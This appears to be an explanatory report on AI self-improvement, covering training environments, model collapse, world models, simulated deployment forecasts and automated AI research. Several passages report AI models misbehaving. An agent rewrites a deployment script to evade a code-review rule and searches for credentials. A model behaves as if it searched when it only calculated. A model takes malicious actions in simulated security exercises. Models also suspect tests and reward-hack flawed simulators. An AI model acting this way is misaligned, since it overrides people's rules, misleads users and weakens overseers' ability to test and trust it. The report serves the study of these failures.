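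OpenAI uses a related method to make its models harder to misuse. One model tries to get another to break its rules, and the second model trains on these attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material such as web pages rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. GPT-Red, an automated system whose approach OpenAI also uses in training, generated the attacks in this test, so the figure may overstate how well Astra would resist a new kind of attack. OpenAI also reports high refusal rates in a separate set of tests, on requests that try to trick the model into giving harmful help. Half of the prompts in those tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

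### AI-made training environments

An agent learning to manage a company's email needs a training environment with a working mailbox. The agent may have to try the task thousands of times, which few real services would allow. Hand-built environments are safe to use but scarce. *Agent World Model* (2026) points out that two well-known collections, τ²-bench and TheMCPCompany, contain only three and five environments.

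Researchers have therefore begun to have language models write the environments. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes a typical system. The system starts with a description of a field, such as air travel, and creates tools and a database structure for it. It then links the tools in a graph and picks a chain of them, such as looking up a booking, checking the fare rules and changing the flight. From this chain it writes a request that a customer might make. Finally, it writes working code for the tools and fills the database. Because the request is based on the chain, the chain provides a rough outline of a correct solution.

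Environments can cost very little to make. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) turns a request such as "generate 10 email management tasks, medium difficulty" into environments with their own mock services, files and grading rules. It produced 1,040 environments with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for $80, or about 8 cents each, while a person needs hours to make one. If an environment fails a check, the software tries again up to three times and then discards the task. *Agent World Model* produced 1,000 environments, each backed by a database. But costs vary with the design. *ASTRA* (2026), whose environments are separate Python programs with exact scoring rules, still describes the expense of writing them as a problem and proposes checking each design before writing code for it.

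Environments can also target a particular weakness. In *TRACE* (2026), the model that designs the environment receives a description of a skill, an account of what another model does wrong and what it should do instead, and records of failed attempts. It then writes a program that generates many different scenarios for practising the skill and gives partial credit for progress. Each new model makes different mistakes, so a fixed set of exercises soon loses its value, but such a system can write new ones for each generation.

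Better models should make better environments, since the work is mostly programming. Building them is therefore a stronger part of the loop than rewriting text. But the low price of the published collections doesn't show that AI can build the environments a frontier company needs. OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 29% of tasks that involved creating environments for training and evaluation, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

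An automatic check can show that an environment runs and that the task can be completed, but it is less good at showing that the task resembles real work. *Learning to Act under Noise* notes that generated environments are often too tidy. If every tool in a simulated airline responds correctly and every customer gives the right booking number, an agent may never learn what to do when a search fails or a customer is confused. The paper adds such problems deliberately, which helps with the kinds the designers thought of. *ASTRA* acknowledges another gap, which is that its agents do not yet practise with a user who replies and changes their mind along the way. All of these environments are ordinary programs, unlike learned simulators, in which a neural network predicts what happens after each action.

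### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In most of these methods, the model improves by trial and error on problems whose solutions a verifier can check. Researchers disagree about whether such training teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. The question matters more for frontier models because they don't have a stronger model's solutions to learn from, as small models do.

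The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models were clearly better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and questions about images when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

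An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers the rate on B to zero. The trained model is more useful, because its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%, but it can now solve only A. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time mostly increased the likelihood of solutions the model could already produce. They found that training on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

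One reply is that the base models may have reached some answers by luck. Answers in the American mathematics competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if another AI model also judged the reasoning to be correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent AIME problems for every number of attempts. This result weakens the evidence from mathematics, but it depends on a model's judgement of the reasoning. Lucky guesses also can't explain the results in programming, where a random program almost never passes the tests.

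Another reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at the chip company Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original model failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the original was weakest. On some mathematics problems where the original was already strong, the researchers saw the narrowing that Yue and colleagues had described.

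Experiments with invented skills give a cleaner test, because researchers know exactly what a model has seen before. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two of them in a row. The model could then apply longer chains, which it had never practised. Training on the model's own correct solutions, without reinforcement learning, did not have this effect. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), who also controlled everything their models had seen, found that reinforcement learning brought real gains only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do.

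These results are fairly consistent with each other. Reinforcement learning can build new abilities by combining old ones, provided that the model succeeds at least occasionally, because otherwise the verifier has nothing to reward. On problems that the model can already solve, training mainly makes it succeed more often and reduces the variety of its outputs. Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters and from much less training than frontier companies now use, so it can't show how far reinforcement learning can extend the abilities of frontier models.

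An agent can also complete more tasks without learning any new steps, just by making fewer mistakes on the ones it knows. If a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time, and its successes can then serve as training data for harder tasks. The loss of variety limits what a successor can learn, because a model that always tries the same approach will rarely find the unusual solutions that could teach its successor most.

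### Model collapse

Errors can build up when each model trains on the output of the one before it. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each new copy on text generated by the previous one. After nine rounds, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

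Rare information disappears first. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this proportion exactly generates 1,000 documents. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them mentions it. A successor trained only on these documents would learn nothing about the disease, and neither would any later model. Over many rounds, the output becomes more uniform. In the same experiments, keeping 10% of the original text in each round greatly reduced the damage.

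*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) examines what happens if each generation adds synthetic data to the existing collection instead of replacing it. The paper gives an exact answer for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let v be the error of the first model, which learned from real data. Every later model learns from data that the previous one labelled, with fresh noise of the same size.

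If each generation's output replaces the previous training data, each model copies its predecessor's error and adds a new, independent error of size v. The total error after n generations is nv, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first.

If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the collection at generation n. Its noise therefore shifts the result by only 1/n as much. Since the error is measured in squares, this adds v/n² to the total, which becomes

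v (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The tenth model has 1.55 times the error of the first, and the thousandth has less than 1.65 times. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments with small language models and models that generate images and molecules. The models got steadily worse when new data replaced the old data, but not when it was added to the old data.

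The result depends on training on everything collected so far, which takes more compute with each generation. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan et al., 2024) kept all the data but trained each model on a fixed-size random sample, and performance declined slowly without collapsing. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) used a stricter definition of collapse and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It showed that even a small fraction of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, because the faults of the synthetic data don't average out. This is compatible with a bounded error, since a model can remain about as good as the first one and still gain nothing from more data of that kind.

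The selection of training examples affects model collapse more than their number does. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) found that using a verifier to choose which synthetic examples to keep could prevent the decline, even when the verifier was imperfect. Theories of collapse mostly assume that a model trains on its predecessor's unfiltered output. A verifier that runs code or checks a proof adds information the predecessor did not have about which of its outputs are correct.

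AI companies keep human data, which is the most important condition. OpenAI trained Astra on web pages collected between about March 2013 and May 2026, alongside material from partners, conversations with users and synthetic data. The older pages date from before language models wrote much of the web, but the newer ones include a growing amount of unlabelled AI-written text, which companies can filter only imperfectly. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether companies meet the other conditions, because they don't disclose the proportions of human and synthetic data or how strictly they select it. In a single round of training, Kang and colleagues found no decline from rephrased text but signs of decline from textbook-style text, especially when it made up two thirds of the mixture. No public experiment has followed frontier-sized models through many generations.

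The feedback loop also requires more than avoiding collapse. In the regression example, accumulating the data keeps the error from growing much, but no later model is better than the first. A successor can improve only if the process adds information the older model did not have, such as the result of running a program or the outcome of a game. In fields where no program can supply this information, companies still pay people to provide it. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work for Astra, even though it had three recent models of its own to generate data.

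## What can be tested in simulation, and what needs the real world?

Ordinary code can imitate a mailbox or a booking system, because programmers know the rules such systems follow. Nobody can write down all the rules for how cloth folds, what a customer will type next or whether a change to a training recipe will help. In these cases, researchers train neural networks to predict the outcome and use the prediction in place of a real trial. Predictions are usually cheaper, faster and safer than trials, so a feedback loop that relied on them could run much faster if they were accurate enough.

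### Training agents inside a world model

To build a world model, or learned simulator, researchers collect recordings of a world and the actions that people or machines took in it, such as video of a game with the player's keystrokes. They then train a neural network to predict the next frame from the last few seconds of video and the next action, as a language model is pre-trained to predict the next token. The trained model can take its own predictions as input, so it can generate a continuous world that responds to whatever an agent does. The agent then practises in that world by reinforcement learning.

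Two generations of the Dreamer agent show how much real experience this can save. Both had to find diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes and requires a long series of tools. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version, which built its world model while playing the game. Every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at the normal 20 steps per second. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), never played the game during training. It learned from a fixed set of recordings and practised only inside its world model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way, and it used a hundredth of the data that an earlier OpenAI agent had needed, though this doesn't show that it succeeds in most games.

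Dreamer 4's world model has 2 billion parameters. About 400 million of them compress each video frame into a short code, and the other 1.6 billion predict how the code changes. Practice inside the world model made the agent more robust and more efficient than agents that only imitated the recorded players. Learning to predict the game also helped the imitation agents, which did better when they started from the world model's internal representations than when they started from Gemma 3, a general-purpose model from Google, or from scratch.

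World models can also create practice environments that nobody has built by hand. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is an agent that converses and follows instructions in three-dimensional games. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that the agent improved in photorealistic worlds created by Genie 3, another of the company's models, using only experience it had generated itself. The paper presents this as a promising path towards robots, but SIMA 2 acts only in virtual worlds. It also has a short memory, because it can take in only a limited stretch of its past if it is to respond quickly.

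### How errors build up

A simulator that gets almost every step right can still go wrong over a long run. If each step matches the real world with probability q, and errors are independent, a run of n steps matches throughout with probability qⁿ.

| Chance that one step is faithful | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

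Twenty minutes of Minecraft is 24,000 steps. If a world model has a 0.999 chance of simulating each step faithfully, its chance of simulating all of them faithfully is less than one in ten billion. To succeed half the time, it could average no more than about one error per 35,000 steps.

Agents like Dreamer therefore practise short stretches in imagination instead of whole games. Each stretch begins from a recorded moment, so an error in one does not carry over to the next. A separate network estimates how promising the situation is at the end of each stretch. Dreamer 4's model also takes in only 192 frames at a time, which is 9.6 seconds of play. If a player walks away from a house and returns a minute later, the model has no record of what the house looked like.

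The formula is too pessimistic in counting every error as fatal, since a leaf of the wrong colour makes no difference to an agent looking for diamonds. But it also leaves out two problems. First, after one error, the world model has to continue from a scene unlike anything in its recordings, which makes another error more likely. Second, training steers the agent towards errors that earn reward. Suppose the world model wrongly produces a diamond once in every thousand blows to a certain kind of rock. A human player might never notice, but an agent that learns by trial and error may learn to do nothing but hit that rock. This is reward hacking, with the simulator as the flawed scorer. A world model can therefore be less accurate for an agent that has trained in it than it is on ordinary recordings.

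### Narrowing the sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when something learned or tested in simulation is used in the real world. One way to reduce it is to deliberately vary the simulation. In 2019, OpenAI trained the software for a robot hand entirely in simulation, where it turned a Rubik's cube for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. The simulator kept changing the cube's size, the friction and many other properties, so the software had to learn movements that worked under all of them and could handle the real hand as one more variation. The physical hand then solved 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest ones. This method covers only the properties the designers thought to vary, and it can make the task harder than necessary.

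Another way is to correct the simulator with real data. Researchers let the agent act in the world, record where the outcome differs from the prediction, retrain the world model on those cases and repeat. This directly addresses the problem of an agent exploiting the simulator's errors, because the agent's behaviour shows where they are. But each round includes real trials, so the loop can't run faster than those trials. The amount of real data matters less if the simulation starts from a real situation and runs only briefly, as in OpenAI's forecasts of its models' behaviour.

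### Simulated users and workplaces

Before OpenAI releases a model, it can now simulate the release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the method, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives more detail. Software takes real conversations between users and an existing model, removes identifying details and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply. Errors have little chance to accumulate because everything before that reply is real. A grading model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, so OpenAI can compare the forecast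 with what happened.

The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For misbehaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But predicting no change from one model to the next would also give a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others.

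That simple prediction was hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better overall. It did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer to the observed rate in 8 of 11 cases. Changes of this size matter most in deciding whether to release a model. The simulation was also compared with OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models. In 13 cases with changes this large, the simulation correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12, and the older tests in 7. Williams and colleagues fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the observed rates, although they had updated the software after the release. They made the other forecasts in retrospect.

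The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again. The model and the messages were the same, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated surroundings, such as the software that ran the model and its tools. These surroundings caused most of the large errors. If they had matched the real ones exactly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

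Surroundings are harder to simulate for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in a single task. OpenAI could not run an unreleased model on live systems, since the test might cause the damage it was supposed to predict, so another language model simulates the tools' responses. In a test on 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, a judging model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge picked the wrong one 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on tasks the model had already done, the rates of misbehaviour were just about within the margin of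 error of the real ones.

OpenAI used this method to forecast how GPT-6 Astra would behave as a coding agent inside the company. It ran Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 past tasks. A monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 times (0.135%). In one flagged case, Astra rewrote a deployment script to get around a rule against releasing unreviewed code. Astra did better than Sol in most respects, but it searched for credentials more often. OpenAI published these forecasts in the Astra system card but gave no rate of misbehaviour from real use afterwards, so outsiders can't check this forecast, though they can check the method against the GPT-5 models.

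The simulation was also less convincing for Astra, fooling the judge 42.6% of the time. In 9.6% of the tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. If Astra behaved better because it suspected a test, the forecast would be too low. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had written that it suspected a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That result is reassuring, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

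Some simulated workplaces are meant to provoke mistakes rather than forecast how often they occur. OpenAI built versions of email, sales and project-management software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Astra, with its standard instructions to ask before taking important actions, caused unintended outcomes in 3.0% of these tasks, compared with 8.0% for Sol. These figures can be used to compare the two models, but the rate in an ordinary office should be lower because the designers chose difficult situations.

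AISI simulated security exercises in which Astra could attack outside software projects. Language models simulated all of the tools, so no real system was at risk. Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in it. If Astra attacked only when it had worked out that the targets weren't real, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. AISI was still testing this when OpenAI published the result.

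Suspicion of a test does not always make a model behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how they will be graded or monitored obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests were still useful for comparing models, because those that scored better tended to do better in real use. Simulations also go out of date, which is a larger problem for a feedback loop. A simulated workplace that seemed real to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of awareness of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Simulators therefore have to improve along with the models they test, although a better model can help build a better simulator.

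### Predicting an experiment's result without running it

The same approach can be applied to research itself. Many promising AI ideas fail when researchers try them, and each trial uses compute. A model that could predict which ideas would work would save much of that compute.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could read descriptions of two methods from published papers and predict which one scored better on the papers' benchmarks. Leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even when an agent looked up related papers for them. A model trained specifically on past results was right 77% of the time. On a set of pairs from language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. On new, unpublished ideas, its accuracy was 63.6%.

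The last figure is the most relevant to an AI company, whose researchers choose among untried ideas. If the company has 100 pairs of ideas and enough chips to test one from each, it would pick the better idea about 50 times by guessing and about 64 times by using this model. That is a useful gain of 28% for the same compute. But the model would still pick the worse idea about 36 times, so it is far from replacing the experiments.

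Training on past results may matter more than general ability for predicting which research ideas will succeed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained for this task matched or beat frontier models. The data came from public leaderboards for language tasks, which contain some errors, and the researchers had not yet measured whether the predictions help people choose ideas in practice.

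*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), from Amazon and several American universities, comes closer to such a test. The researchers collected records of more than 2,600 experiments in nine areas, including pre-training and running finished models. The experiments took over 171,000 hours on H100 chips, an average of about 66 hours each. A language model then ranked untried changes by how well it predicted they would work. When it could draw on lessons from earlier experiments in the same area, the correlation between its ranking and the true one rose by 0.27, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. These lessons could improve the ranking more than switching to another language model or letting it reason for longer.

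The researchers also used the predictions in an automated search that proposed changes over several rounds but could select only a fixed number of them. Lessons from the same area made the best improvement found 15.8% larger, and lessons from other areas made it 11.6% larger. The second result suggests that a company's old experiments can help the feedback loop in areas where the company has run few. A large laboratory adds to these records every day, which can improve its later predictions.

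Prediction works best as a way to decide what to test first. A predictor learns from past experiments, so it is likely to be least reliable about the ideas that differ most from them, including those that could bring the largest gains. If agents generate 10,000 ideas and a company tests the ten with the highest predicted scores, the predictor will have overrated many of those ten. Running the experiments exposes these errors, and the results can then be used to correct the predictor. Using the predictor as a reward in training, as *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* suggests, would encourage agents to find ideas it overrates. Small training runs offer an intermediate step between a prediction and a full-scale test.

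### What still needs the world

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, objects that self-improvement needs hardware and demanding real-world tests, Live Science reports. An AI system that has only designed its successor has not shown that the successor works. Someone has to build the machines the successor runs on, including the chips, and test it under conditions that its designer did not choose.

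A computer can check code and mathematics by itself. If an agent writes a faster program for a chip, running the program on that chip is the real test. A formal proof is valid whether or not anyone reads it. Much of AI research can also be tested this way, since a training run is a real experiment that takes place inside a computer. But these tests don't cover everything people would want from a better AI system. A successor that writes better proofs may be no better at handling fragile objects or angry customers, and a computer can't establish that it is better without a simulation of those things that someone has checked against reality.

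The drawbacks of real-world trials are clearest in robotics. If a hundred robots each repeat a two-minute task day and night, they complete 72,000 trials a day. At that rate, they would need about 20 months to match the 44 million games that AlphaZero played against itself in nine hours. More robots would help, but each one costs money, wears out and can break things. A world model reduces the number of physical trials needed, but the final test still has to run on a physical robot, at the robot's speed.

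People are difficult to simulate because they respond to the model. OpenAI's forecasts replay messages that users wrote to an older model, and users may ask a more capable one for different things. For GPT-5.4, this mismatch caused smaller errors than the simulated surroundings did, but GPT-5.4 was a modest step from its predecessor, and a larger step could change what people ask for much more. The average error was a factor of 2.44 when the forecasts used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when they used recent conversations from OpenAI's own service. WildChat's users also differed in other ways, so the age of the conversations may explain only part of the difference. The forecasts also cover only a single reply, so they miss anything that develops as a user and a model react to each other over weeks.

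A simulation can miss rare failures if its sample is too small. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would happen about ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. The Astra simulation found no cases of the most serious category, in which a bad action forms part of a broader plan. With 54,218 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming the simulation was realistic and the monitor missed nothing. Testers can look for rare failures by setting traps for the model, as AISI did, but this shows only that a failure is possible, not how often it will happen.

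Simulation helps least when there is no score to predict. The models that forecast research results learned from benchmarks, where it is clear which method did better. No benchmark records whether a new line of research will still seem worthwhile in three years, or whether a company that followed an agent's strategic advice did better than it would have otherwise. Training a predictor for these questions requires many past cases with known outcomes, and to get those outcomes someone first has to pursue the research or follow the advice, wait, and decide what counts as success.

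## Can agents carry out AI research on their own?

When an experiment produces a clear score, an AI agent can make substantial progress without help. It proposes a change, writes the code, runs it and compares the score with the best so far. The agent keeps the change and builds on it if the score is better, and otherwise returns to the previous version and tries something else. Andrej Karpathy popularized this procedure in March 2026 with autoresearch, a short public program that applies it to training a small language model. Many automated research systems use variations of the procedure that differ mainly in what the score measures and how much people decide beforehand.

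### One search, step by step

*Auto-Optim* (Somov, 2026) describes one such search in detail. The video company HeyGen wanted to speed up a decoder, the part of a video model that turns compressed output into pictures, on an H100 chip. It gave Anthropic's coding agent a timing test, a file of rules and a quality check that the agent could not alter. Every new version's output had to match the original decoder's video.

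The original took 14.47 seconds. Storing numbers with less precision cut that to 8.42 seconds, and other standard techniques brought it down to 6.64. Then the agent got stuck and kept adjusting compiler settings for gains of a fraction of a percent. HeyGen's engineers added a rule that counted gains below 1% as noise, but didn't give the agent the answer. After two such gains in a row, it had to make a structural change to the part of the program that took the most time. A few experiments later, it rewrote the way the decoder stores intermediate results, and the time fell to 4.82 seconds. After 18 experiments, it finished at 4.79 seconds, about three times as fast as the original.

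HeyGen's engineers had needed 105 experiments to reach the same speed when they steered the work themselves. The company says the agent's run had no human in the loop, but the new rule came from people who already knew that a much faster version existed. Engineers without that knowledge might have accepted 6.64 seconds as the limit.

Any search of this kind needs protection against noise. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that make no real difference, and random variation gives each one a 5% chance of looking like an improvement. The agent will keep about five of them and report progress. If it tests each apparent improvement a second time, only about one false gain will survive in every four such searches. This adds about five runs, which is easy if each takes seconds. But if each run uses a thousand chips for a week, a laboratory may have to skip the retests and accept the uncertainty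 about which gains are real.

### Making code run faster

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps a collection of programs instead of a single best version. Software picks some of the better ones, Google's Gemini models suggest changes to them, and automatic evaluators score the results. Good programs join the collection and become starting points for later changes. Keeping several versions makes the search less likely to get stuck on one approach. People supply the first program and the scoring code.

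Google used AlphaEvolve on the software that trains Gemini. It made an important kernel 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of the training time. A 1% saving is less than a day in a three-month run, but that is worth a lot of money on a cluster large enough to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said they took months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve. They are still among the most solid results in automated AI research, because Google measured them on the systems it wanted to improve.

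Anthropic's best-known figures come from a test on a much smaller system. *When AI builds itself* explains that Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

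Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a real-world training speedup, because the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have already spent years tuning the software for frontier training runs, so it has far less room for improvement. The comparison between models is more informative, because both started from the same code. Anthropic gives no figure for what a person could reach in a week, so the comparison with people is incomplete.

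More agents can try more changes, but someone has to time and check each one. In *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026), more than a thousand agents wrote kernels for Nvidia's B200 chip at the same time. An archive stored every correct kernel along with the versions it came from. A language model read the archive, picked a kernel to improve or a new design to try, and gave each agent one direction to follow. On the 209 problems in a benchmark's public rankings, the resulting kernels ran 4.40 times as fast as the reference versions, and on 11 November they held first place in three of the rankings.

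Dumoulin also compared the language model with a conventional search program run for the same length of time. The language model did better on 35 of 38 problems by making 2.4 times as many correct attempts. Fixing one problem with how the system restarted let it evaluate kernels 3.6 times as fast. The paper concludes that the rate of reliable measurements, rather than the number of agents, limits such a search. An extra agent doesn't help if its kernel has to wait for a chip to run on.

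The word "reliable" matters in that conclusion because the usual correctness test can miss serious faults. A kernel typically passes if its output is close enough to a reference on a few random inputs of one size. Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, applied twelve stricter checks to 2,638 machine-written kernels that another system had already accepted. Of these, 39.5% had faults that rounding could not explain, such as giving different answers from run to run or failing when the input size changed. In a training run, such a kernel could damage a model without causing any visible error. The audit covered a different system from Dumoulin's, so it is not evidence against those kernels, but it does show that a speedup means little unless we know how strict the correctness test was.

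### Changing how a model learns

A faster kernel should produce the same output as the old one, so a computer can check it by comparing the two outputs. A change to the training recipe produces a different model, so each trial requires training and measuring that model.

Autoresearch lets an AI agent test changes to training code quickly and with little computing power. The agent may edit only one file, and each experiment trains a small language model on a single chip for five minutes. The software then measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. At that rate the agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. In a run of about two days, Karpathy's agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That averages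 slightly less than 0.6% per change. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, and some of the agent's changes fixed things he had missed.

In a public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible by improving the optimizer, the rule that decides how each error changes the model's parameters. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tested 18 AI models on this task, in 153 attempts without human help. The best attempt, by Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, which came from a much larger effort. Opus 5 closed 53.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9% and GPT-5.5 only 8.1%. The ranking is rough because the attempts varied in length and some were still running.

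Fable 5 also made the easy gains early, then slowed down. Prime Intellect's percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600. Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps within a day, saving about 280, but took more than another week to save 284 more and reach 2,726.

ASI-ARCH, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, searches for new neural network architectures, meaning ways to arrange the calculations inside a network. The standard design compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. ASI-ARCH looks for "linear attention" designs, which keep a running summary instead, so doubling the length of the text only doubles the work. The system proposes a design and gives its reasons, writes the code, trains a model and analyses the result before proposing the next design.

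According to the newsletter AI Central, ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU hours (hours of work by a single chip) and found 105 designs that beat the existing ones under controlled conditions. Each experiment took about 11 GPU hours on average, and 6% led to a successful design. Earlier automated searches chose among options that people had laid out, whereas ASI-ARCH comes up with its own. People still chose linear attention as the subject and decided how to compare the designs. Finding 105 designs is also less impressive than it sounds, because many similar designs can beat the same competitor by a little and a developer needs only one. AI Central considers the process slow and suggests that a researcher might have explored the same ground in some months of sustained work.

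### Training a finished model further

PostTrainBench, a benchmark introduced in March 2026, covers the stage after pre-training. An agent gets an open base model, one H100 chip and ten hours to improve the model's results on a given test. It decides how to divide the time among collecting data, writing training code and trying different methods. The human baseline is the score of the versions released by the models' developers, who spent far more than ten hours on them. The results below come from Clark's August 2026 newsletter issue, *Import AI 468*. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which made all the models in the table.

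| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% |
| Locus, running Claude Opus 5 | 44.7% |
| Human baseline | 51.1% |

Locus, software from the start-up Intology, organises how a language model does research. It raised Opus 5's score by more than 10 points without changing the model, a larger gain than moving from Opus 5 to Fable 5. The benchmark's creators verified the result and checked for cheating. Clark concludes that current tests underestimate how much AI research today's models can do, because nobody has yet built the best software around them. He expected agents to pass the human baseline before the end of 2026.

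On a variant without the ten-hour limit, Locus scored 51.6% using more than 4,000 hours of H100 time, while Opus 4.8 without Locus scored 44.3%. Locus's score is higher than that of the developers' released version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model. The result shows that agents can turn a large amount of compute into progress without human direction, but it cannot be fairly compared with the scores in the table.

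### OpenAI's "High" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI runs its own tests of this kind under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling dangerous abilities that covers AI self-improvement along with biological, chemical and cyber risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November and quoted by Mowshowitz, found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold but GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, does not. OpenAI calls Astra the first such model it has deployed externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached the threshold earlier.

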